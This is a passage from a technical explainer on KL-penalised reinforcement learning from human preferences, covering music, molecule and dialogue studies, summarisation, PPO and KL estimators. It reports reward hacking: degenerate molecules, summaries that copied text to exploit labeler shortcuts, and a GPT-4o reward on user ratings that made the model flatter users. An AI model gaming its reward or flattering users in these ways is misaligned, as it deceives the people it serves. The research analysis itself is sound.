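| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

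Repetition almost vanished. At β = 0.5, a penalty of 100 is equivalent to 200 nats, which probably far exceeded any preference of the reference model, so the rule worked much like a ban.

A reward of 3 for having a single highest and a single lowest note had little effect. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the reward was too small, but at β = 0.5 it should multiply a melody's odds by e⁶, or about 400. The discount factor of 0.5 probably explains more, because it reduces a reward that arrives ten notes later to about a thousandth of its value. It also shrinks later KL penalties, so these models were not trained towards exactly the target distribution for whole melodies.

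For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the rules alone. The average log-probability of its notes under the reference model fell to −3.65, a probability of 0.026, or 1 in 38. There were 38 possible actions at each step, so the notes were close to random under the reference model. The three versions with a prior stayed above this level over 3 million training steps. G-learning stayed closest to the data and earned slightly less reward from the rules.

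In an online listening test, people heard pairs of melodies and said which they preferred, giving 192 ratings in all. Listeners rated melodies from all three versions of Sequence Tutor significantly higher than those from the pretrained LSTM. Q-learning and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly from each other, but both beat G-learning, whose melodies Jaques and colleagues call "energetic and chaotic". The test did not include the network trained on rules alone, so it shows that fine-tuning made the melodies more pleasing, but not how much the prior contributed.

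### Molecules

In the second experiment, the LSTM generated molecules as SMILES strings, which encode a molecule's atoms and bonds as text. Only 30.3% of the pretrained model's strings were valid, meaning that they described a possible molecule. Jaques and colleagues based the reward on validity, ease of synthesis, QED (a standard measure of drug-likeness) and logP, which measures how a compound divides between water and the oily solvent octanol. They used Ψ-learning with β = 2.85.

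The share of valid strings rose to 35.8%, average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. Average QED fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although QED was part of the reward. The fine-tuned model generated simpler molecules with more carbon. These tend to be valid, easy to synthesise and high in logP, so they gained more on the other reward terms than they lost on QED.

The reward function also needed repairs. Jaques and colleagues found that a model could score well by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. They added penalties for strings shorter, and runs of carbon longer, than any in the training data. The KL penalty is a weak defence against carbon chains in particular, because it penalises tokens that are unlikely under the pretrained model, and that model already predicts carbon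 most of the time.

Neither experiment used people's judgments in training. The researchers wrote the rewards as rules, and people judged only the finished melodies. Nobody checked whether the molecules matched what a chemist would want.

### Learning from recorded conversations

Some of the same researchers later tried to get the reward from people's behaviour. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's response. They then trained new bots on this fixed set. Reinforcement learning normally alternates between acting and learning, but a bot that learns live from strangers can pick up offensive behaviour before anyone has checked it. Training offline lets developers test the bot before releasing it.

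The reward was a weighted sum of seven signals. Five used hand-written formulas to score real users' reactions: the sentiment of the user's messages, whether it improved over the conversation, how many words the user wrote, how long the conversation lasted, and how often the user typed "ha". The other two were how similar the bot's response was in meaning to the user's message, and whether the bot asked a question, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

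Q-learning is particularly unreliable in this setting because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4, and Q-learning will use it as the value of the state. Fox and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. The error then spreads to the value estimates for earlier tokens, whose targets depend on it.

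An agent that can explore tends to correct this problem, because it tries the overrated token, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. An agent trained offline can't try the token, so it never gets that correction. The estimates are also worst for tokens that rarely or never appear in the recorded conversations, so taking the maximum pushes the policy towards the behaviour the data cover least.

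Jaques and colleagues used a pretrained dialogue model as the prior, with the same per-token reward as in Sequence Tutor and β = 2. A token with a prior probability of one in a million has a log-probability of −13.8, so its estimated reward has to exceed that of a near-certain token by about 28 before the policy prefers it. Moderate overestimates therefore no longer matter. Ψ-learning helps further by replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp, which is softer.

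They also made the estimates more pessimistic. They ran the target network five times with dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units on each run, and used the lowest of the five estimates. The estimates should vary most where data are scarce, so taking the lowest penalizes unfamiliar tokens.

### How people rated the bots

Ninety people talked to the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The bot trained with KL-control and Ψ-learning scored a total of 14.67 out of 35, compared with 11.91 for plain Q-learning on the same batch of data. The 11.91 looks like a misprint, since the five ratings behind it add up to 10.92, which would make the gap larger. Adding only the dropout bound to plain Q-learning gave 11.07, so the prior seems to account for most of the improvement.

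The plain Q-learning bot learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 tokens it was allowed, and it produced questions such as "where did you say to me?". The KL-control bots wrote more plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful, presumably because people had reacted well to such messages in the recorded conversations.

Results also depended on how the algorithm used the prior. The study tested a version of batch-constrained Q-learning, an existing offline method that draws candidate tokens from the prior and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It scored only 10.58. Jaques and colleagues explain that the Q-network had no term for the prior and drifted away from it during training, until its estimates for ordinary language became unreliable. Drawing candidates from the prior didn't help because the network ranked them badly. They add that their version omits a component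 of the original method that may be important.

All these comparisons are between bots trained with reinforcement learning. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the KL-control bots drew better reactions than the pretrained model they started from, but not better quality ratings. The appendix of the follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives the pretrained model's score as 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the KL-control bot with Ψ-learning. The prior had limited the damage from a poor learning signal, but the trained bot was still worse to talk to than the pretrained model.

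### Reactions or votes

Users could also vote individual responses up or down, so Jaques and colleagues could compare implicit signals with explicit ones. They trained a separate bot on each signal, always with KL-control. The bot trained on user sentiment scored 15.40 and the one trained on votes scored 13.00. They conclude that learning preferences from implicit signals scales better, because voting is a chore and users seldom did it, whereas every message carries some sentiment.

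The evidence for this is fairly weak. The margins of error were about 1.5 points either way, so the two ranges overlap. Bots trained on two of the implicit signals, laughter (12.98) and similarity of meaning (12.43), scored no better than the one trained on votes. Votes were also much rarer, so the feedback differed in amount as well as kind, and the experiment doesn't show that reactions are more informative than the same number of deliberate judgments.

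### The 2020 follow-up

The follow-up kept the algorithm but changed most of the rest. It used 45,179 exchanges, left after the researchers removed profanity and invalid messages, and a simpler pretrained model. Its 80 new raters talked to each bot for at least six turns instead of three. Votes were too sparse to train on directly, but the researchers used them to choose the rewards. They computed 30 candidate signals and kept those that tended to be higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, did not meet this criterion, but new rewards for avoiding repetition did.

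| Model | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL-control, Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with dropout bound | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 (probably 10.92) | 8.70 |

KL-control again did better than the other offline methods but worse than its pretrained prior. The order of Ψ-learning and Q-learning reversed, so the melodies and the two dialogue studies give no clear reason to prefer either.

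The pretrained model and the fine-tuned bots differed most in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the best KL-control bot 2.65. The fine-tuned bots repeated themselves more, even though the reward now discouraged repetition. They drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the pretrained model did, but people thought the conversations were worse. Jaques and colleagues suggest that with so little data, the bots had narrowed down to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. They also say that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

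The bots trained on single signals support the second explanation. All eight scored higher than the Ψ-learning bot trained on the combined reward. The best, trained only to avoid repetition, scored 15.48, slightly below the pretrained model. The bot trained on votes did about as well as the one trained on user sentiment (14.53 against 14.40), so sentiment's advantage from 2019 did not reappear.

Both studies used β = 2. A large enough value would have recovered most of the lost rating, but the model would have learned almost nothing from the conversations. The KL penalty only controls how far the model moves towards higher reward, so if people prefer the pretrained model to anything in that direction, the best setting is a penalty strong enough to keep the model unchanged.

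The same algorithm can improve on its prior when the reward is right. In an appendix, Jaques and colleagues tested it on cart-pole, a standard control task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the score measures the actual goal. They trained a prior to imitate recorded play, then fine-tuned it on the recordings with KL-control. Across 50 runs in each of four conditions, including one with deliberately noisy recordings, the fine-tuned policy outperformed the imitator, plain Q-learning and the policy that had made the recordings. Cart-pole has only two actions, compared with 20,000 in open-ended conversation, so this result can't settle what went wrong in dialogue, but it suggests that the reward was more at fault than the penalty. By then, Ziegler and colleagues had instead trained a reward model on people's explicit comparisons.

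## Reward models and KL-penalised reinforcement learning in language models

Ziegler and colleagues combined their reward model with the KL penalty from the music and dialogue studies. They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, either in a positive, happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. OpenAI and others later scaled up the same procedure to make chat assistants.

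### Four samples and one choice

The reference model first generates four responses to each prompt, and a labeler picks the best. Offering four responses instead of two yields more information for the time the labeler spends reading the prompt.

The researchers then train a reward model on these choices. Its loss for each one is

loss = −log [exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))]

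With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the four responses currently have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The predicted probability that the labeler picks the first is 0.53, so the loss is 0.63 if they do and 2.63 if they pick the last.

The policy is a separate copy of the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to train the policy and the reward model as one network, which might have helped the reward model keep up with the policy as it learned to exploit it. This didn't work because they had at most 60,000 human choices, compared with 2 million sampled responses. A shared network needed many passes over the human data to stay good at both tasks, which made it overfit.

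A reward model trained only on the reference model's outputs may score outputs inaccurately once the policy has moved away from the reference model. The researchers therefore compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, labelers rated only samples from the reference model. In the online version, labelers kept rating samples from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

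### What PPO does

The policy is trained to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

whose average over the policy's own responses is the KL-regularised objective. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs OpenAI's original code, gives an example of how the program divides R among tokens. The prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". The reference model gives the three response tokens log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After one update, the policy gives them −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23, so the log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. If the reward model scores the response at 0.4 and β is 0.15, the tokens receive rewards of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. (The post's own version of this sum omits the minus sign in front of β.) The score itself arrives only at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token. Ziegler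 and colleagues used no discounting, so the token rewards add up to exactly R.

PPO then repeats a cycle:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses (1,024 at a time for the style tasks).
2. The program computes the token rewards. An extra output of the policy network estimates how much reward was still to come at each point in the response.
3. The program compares the reward that followed each token with this estimate. The difference is the token's advantage.
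4. A few gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones.

Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch. The advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, π_old, and become less accurate as the policy changes. PPO therefore limits how much the policy can gain from changing on any one batch. For each token with advantage A, it maximises

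min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where ratio = π(token) / π_old(token)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad token's by more than 20%, does not increase the objective further.

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with π_old, which changes with every batch, whereas the penalty compares it with the fixed π_ref. Clipping would not prevent a token's probability from rising by 20% in every batch, which would make the token about 9,000 times as likely after 50 batches. The log-ratio for that token would then be 9.1, and the penalty would subtract β times that amount from the reward whenever the policy used the token.

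Clipping has no effect in many runs. Lambert notes that developers often run PPO and GRPO with only one gradient step per batch. On that step the policy is still identical to π_old, so every ratio is 1, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. Tülu 3 used four steps per batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

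### Steering towards a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β. After each batch, it computes

error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

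Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.150 and the policy has reached 13 nats. The relative error is 0.3, which the program clips to 0.2, so β rises to 0.153. If the KL divergence is 9.5 nats on the next batch, the error is −0.05 and β falls to 0.152.

β can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. A run of 2 million responses has about 1,950 batches, which is plenty of time to settle. The slow adjustment also keeps β from jumping about with every noisy measurement, but it can't stop a sudden move. When Hugging Face repeated the style experiments with a larger GPT-2 and a target of 6 nats, one run reached 17.5. The cause seems to have been a small difference between two software libraries' versions of Adam, a standard optimiser, which made the early updates too large. A KL target set this way is therefore not a hard cap.

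The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. For the summaries, the researchers instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### Training without the penalty

Before using human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on a smaller GPT-2, using the classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human judgment. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote nearly the same "easily easily easily" gibberish after three unrelated passages. The classifier gave such text an average log-odds of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

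They also tried rewarding the policy for randomness instead of penalising it for leaving the reference model. The policy produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", with the same average score. The randomness bonus keeps the entropy part of the KL penalty but drops the part that favours text likely under the reference model. This suggests that the dropped part keeps the text readable.

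The KL penalty encourages variety and keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. It also helps define the style tasks, because the researchers asked labelers only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

Because the reward in this test was a known function, reweighting samples from the reference model gave an estimate of the target distribution's expected reward. After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policies were still well short of this estimate at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The reward model did not need much data, since with 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

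### Happier and more vivid stories

For the style tasks with human labelers, the reference model was GPT-2 further trained on a collection of books. Each prompt was a short excerpt, and the policy wrote the next 24 tokens. A majority vote of three labelers decided each comparison, across 1,024 excerpts.

People preferred the model fine-tuned on only 5,000 human choices to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 choices or with online labels did no better beyond the noise. The researchers cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples, which may be why so little data was enough.

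In 77% of excerpts, people also preferred the sentiment model trained on human choices to the one trained on the review classifier. A classifier of product reviews measures something related to, but evidently different from, happiness in fiction.

The samples show that the policy learned to convey happiness largely through smiles. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model continues with ordinary dialogue, such as "Hello, can I help you?", while the policeman smiles in all three of the fine-tuned model's continuations. Seven of the nine random samples that the paper prints from the fine-tuned model mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from the untuned model. The fine-tuned model's sentences are still fluent and fit the scene, so the penalty worked.

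The people who judged the models came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training labels, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness of the evaluation. The result shows that the policy learned what those labelers choose, but not that their choices reflect what other people want.

### Summaries that copied

On the summarisation tasks, this weakness mattered a great deal. The main models used 60,000 labels, collected online. Labelers compared their summaries with several alternatives:

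| Preference-tuned model compared with | Wins, Reddit | Wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised, then preference fine-tuning | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

A win rate of 96% over human writers looks like a triumph, but the last row gives a reason for suspicion. Labelers liked the model's summaries slightly less than the opening sentences of the text. The model had in fact learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, reports what share of each model's sentences appeared word for word in the source. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model for accuracy:

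| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model didn't copy blindly. It usually skipped greetings and other preambles, although the untuned model did so too.

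Copying partly makes sense given the labelers' instructions, which were to mark down inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The untuned model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made them false.

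But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, though some were poor. One Reddit user had summed up their own post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers concluded that labelers, who wanted to work fast, had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The paper's appendix offers weak support for this. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same best sample 46% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher did so only 38% of the time, as one would expect if labelers shared a shortcut. However, the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points, and the main text assigns the two percentages differently.

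The KL penalty could do little to prevent this copying, because copied sentences are fluent and the reference model already produced some. Raising the probability of copying from 4% to 100% adds roughly log(1/0.04), or 3.2 nats, of KL divergence per sentence. At β = 0.03, the resulting penalty is about 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation of the reward. The starting point made a much bigger difference. When the researchers began preference training from the supervised model, which had learned to paraphrase, the policy copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 30% on news.

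Online labels seemed to help here, unlike in the style tasks. On both datasets, labelers preferred the online model to an offline one trained on the same number of labels about 65% of the time. But these comparisons are noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labelers to measure the variation.

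### The reversed sign

The most instructive result in the paper was an accident. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the net effect was a policy that sought low-scoring text while still staying close to natural language. In other words, it maximised

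−r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The target distribution for this objective is π_ref × exp(−r/β), normalised. The sign of r is the opposite of what was intended, so the distribution reweights the reference model towards the outputs the labelers liked least.

The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Because a bug had reversed the sign of the reward, the policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to halt a run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

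The penalty worked as designed, but it made the outcome worse. Without it, the bug would have produced gibberish, which is useless but harmless. Instead, the output was fluent and, in the paper's words, "maximally bad". The penalty favours text that the reference model might produce, which might include many objectionable things because that model was trained on a large amount of human writing. The penalty therefore protects fluency, but it protects values only to the extent that the reference model's output already reflects them.

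If one in a thousand of the reference model's continuations is explicit, a policy that writes only explicit continuations, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1,000) = 6.9 nats from the reference model. This is well within the 10-nat budget used in the sentiment experiments. A budget of that size lets a policy restrict itself to any type of output that the reference model produces at least once in about 22,000 samples.

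### From summaries to assistants

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the copying on the quality of their data, and in particular on online collection, which made it hard to catch careless labelers in time. They planned to collect labels in large batches instead, retraining the reward model and policy between batches. Stiennon and colleagues did this in OpenAI's next summarisation project in 2020, and also used a supervised summarisation model as the starting point and reference.

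InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, applied this method to general requests. As Lambert describes it, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. It then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The objective also included some ordinary pretraining, to reverse drops in performance on standard language tests. By the time ChatGPT appeared, these three steps were the accepted way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

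Other groups found the method sensitive to details barely covered in the papers. Hugging Face matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks only after tracking down many of them. For example, omitting a division by the sampling temperature made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and worsened the results. The team did not try to fully reproduce the summarisation work, because training was brittle and a single run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 in computing. In the run they describe, the reward rose but the "smart copier" behaviour did not appear.

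Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, had more success reproducing the 2020 summarisation work. They rebuilt the pipeline with the open Pythia language models and documented more than 20 implementation details that mattered. The quality gains grew with model size, as OpenAI had reported, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the method works and that the original results did not depend on private data or code.

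### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Training on human preferences is now one of several stages. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), an overview of how language models work, lists four methods that developers combine: RLHF, DPO, fine-tuning on the model's own best samples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The recipes Lambert describes differ mainly in how they order and weight such stages.

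Tülu 3 (2024) was fine-tuned first on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs using DPO, which needs no separate reward model but still compares the policy with a reference model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

Training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, relied far more on verifiable problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off. It used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 filtered examples, a quarter of them general queries, for another round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek used preference reward models only in the final stage, alongside verifiable rewards.

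In several recent recipes, developers make copies of an instruction-following model and train each to be an expert in a different domain, mostly through reinforcement learning. They then combine the experts into a single student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities that the experts give to each token. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from December 2025, was the first model with a published account of this. Kimi K3 combined nine experts, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each combined more than ten. Such distillation usually minimises a KL divergence too, but here that is the training signal, and it moves the student towards better models instead of keeping it near an old one.

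A penalty towards a fixed reference model is still standard when the reward is learned. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes this penalty in its definition of RLHF and says it is meant to preserve language quality and limit over-optimisation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) says only that developers "often" add one. Many developers have dropped the penalty when a program can check the answer. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained without it, because their runs were longer and their rewards harder to exploit.

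The algorithm has changed more than the objective. Many developers now use GRPO, which doesn't need PPO's estimate of future reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will have more impact. The model writes several answers to each question, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, they get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The objective still includes clipping relative to the policy that wrote the answers and a KL penalty towards a reference model.

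*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards from a judge model instead of a network trained on human choices. Its short run of 80 steps, with 256 responses each, keeps a KL penalty towards the starting policy (β = 0.04). Commercial assistants can combine several learned rewards. According to Lambert's lecture on OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward outweighed the main ones, and the model began to flatter its users.

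These examples come mostly from academic papers and from developers who publish their models' weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't release full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of it still uses a KL penalty or how strong that penalty is.

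## Computing the penalty and choosing the reference model

The exact KL divergence over whole responses has too many terms to compute (about 10⁵¹¹ for responses of 100 tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary), so training programs estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. Several common estimation methods apply a different penalty from the one in the objective, and one applies no penalty.

### Three estimates

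For a token that the policy has sampled, let q be the ratio of its two probabilities, π_ref/π. Most programs use one of these estimates:

k1 = −log q

k2 = (log q)² / 2

k3 = q − 1 − log q

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, proposed k2 and k3 in a blog post.

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, q is 0.2 and the estimates are 1.61, 1.30 and 0.81. If the probabilities are swapped, q is 5 and the estimates are −1.61, 1.30 and 2.39. The table shows both cases in a vocabulary of three tokens.

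| Token | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Underused | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Unchanged | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The true divergence is 0.64 nats, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is too high on average. k1 is the noisiest. k3 adds q − 1 to k1, which cancels some of the noise. This doesn't change the average, because the reference model's probabilities sum to one and so q − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples. k3 is also never negative.

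k3 behaves badly when the policy has nearly abandoned a token that the reference model likes. If the policy gives such a token probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, k3 is 493 and k1 is −6.2. The policy samples the token once in a thousand draws, and that one draw then swamps the rest.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the estimates on random distributions over 100 outcomes. They found that k3 was more accurate than k1. With few samples, k2 was also more accurate than k1, but its bias stopped it from improving as the number of samples grew.

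The models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not just the sampled one, so a program can also calculate the KL divergence between the next-token distributions exactly and use sampling only for the preceding text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops this approach, which keeps the estimate correct on average and reduces its noise but requires more computation.

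### A good value with the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate is enough to monitor a run. Training also needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the parameters alters both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample comes up:

gradient of the average of k = average of ∇k + average of (k × ∇log π)

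Most training code computes only one of these terms. Adding the estimate to the loss gives the first term, because the software differentiates the estimate but treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives the second, because the software then treats the estimate as a constant, and reinforcement learning makes heavily penalised samples less likely. Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward, while GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss.

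The next table shows which way each choice moves the tokens' logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities) in the three-token example.

| Estimate and placement | Overused | Underused | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.48 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.48 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.48 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
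| k2 in the reward | −0.26 | −0.05 | +0.31 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.26 |

The derivative of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because probabilities always sum to one. Using k1 in the reward is therefore correct, since the term this omits averages to zero. For the same reason, using k1 in the loss adds only noise, whatever the value of β.

The derivative of k2 is log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π, which is the same term that k1 contributes to the gradient when it is included in the reward. So k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a combined estimate, called k3+, that has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

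k3 in the loss has the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The k1 part of it averages to zero, so the whole effect comes from q − 1, which was only there to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out how accidental this is. Multiplying q − 1 by any constant would leave the average of the estimate unchanged, but it would multiply the strength of the penalty by that constant.

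A penalty on KL(π_ref, π) still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × β / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Take again the three answers with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the target distribution is 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, but k3 in the loss aims for 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65. At β = 0.5 the error goes the other way, and the best answer gets 0.82 instead of 0.89. Adjusting β can't make the two optima coincide.

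k3 in the reward gives the exact gradient minus the gradient of KL(π_ref, π). The two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model. Further away, their difference can push in the wrong direction. In the example, the underused token has the highest penalty (2.39), so training makes it even rarer, which raises its penalty again. k2 in the reward has a milder form of this fault, because it charges the same for using a token too little as for using it too much.

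Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. A developer can also choose KL(π_ref, π) deliberately. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats both directions as legitimate and derives the correct loss for each. But a developer who states the penalty as KL(π, π_ref) and then implements k3 in the loss has not trained on the stated objective.

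### The effect on later tokens

The gradient for a whole response is more complicated because each token affects the ones after it. Suppose the policy and the reference model are equally likely to open with "Well", but the policy's continuations after "Well" diverge from the reference model by 5 nats more than its continuations after other openings. The full gradient makes "Well" less likely, but a loss that sums k2 over tokens does not, because the log-ratio at "Well" is zero.

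The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Putting k1 in the reward does this if each token gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. The result for k2 in the loss holds only for one token at a time.

### Stale samples

All of this assumes that the current policy generated the samples. Samples become stale when the program takes several gradient steps on one batch, or when some machines generate responses while others update the policy.

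k1 in the loss is then actively harmful. Minimising it lowers the probability of whatever the old policy wrote, and nothing sets a limit. This may be what happened in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trained language models that don't have to write from left to right. With k1, the estimated divergence plunged below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the gradients grew out of control. The paper settled on k2, which has the right gradient and avoids the exponential in k3.

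The standard remedy for stale samples is to weight each one by the ratio π/π_old, called the importance weight. If the old policy gave a token probability 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.4, the token counts twice. Using weight × k1 or weight × k3 in the loss gives the right gradient for the token-level divergence, provided the weight is differentiated too. GRPO leaves the weight out of its KL term, so Zhang and colleagues describe its gradient as biased. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, identify the same omission as a source of error. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, an unweighted k2 is also biased on stale samples, though usually less so than k1 or k3.

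Correcting the divergence of a whole response is harder, because the response's weight is the product of its token weights. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the response's weight is about 21,000. A few such responses would dominate a batch, so in practice developers use token weights or no weights.

### What the choice does in training

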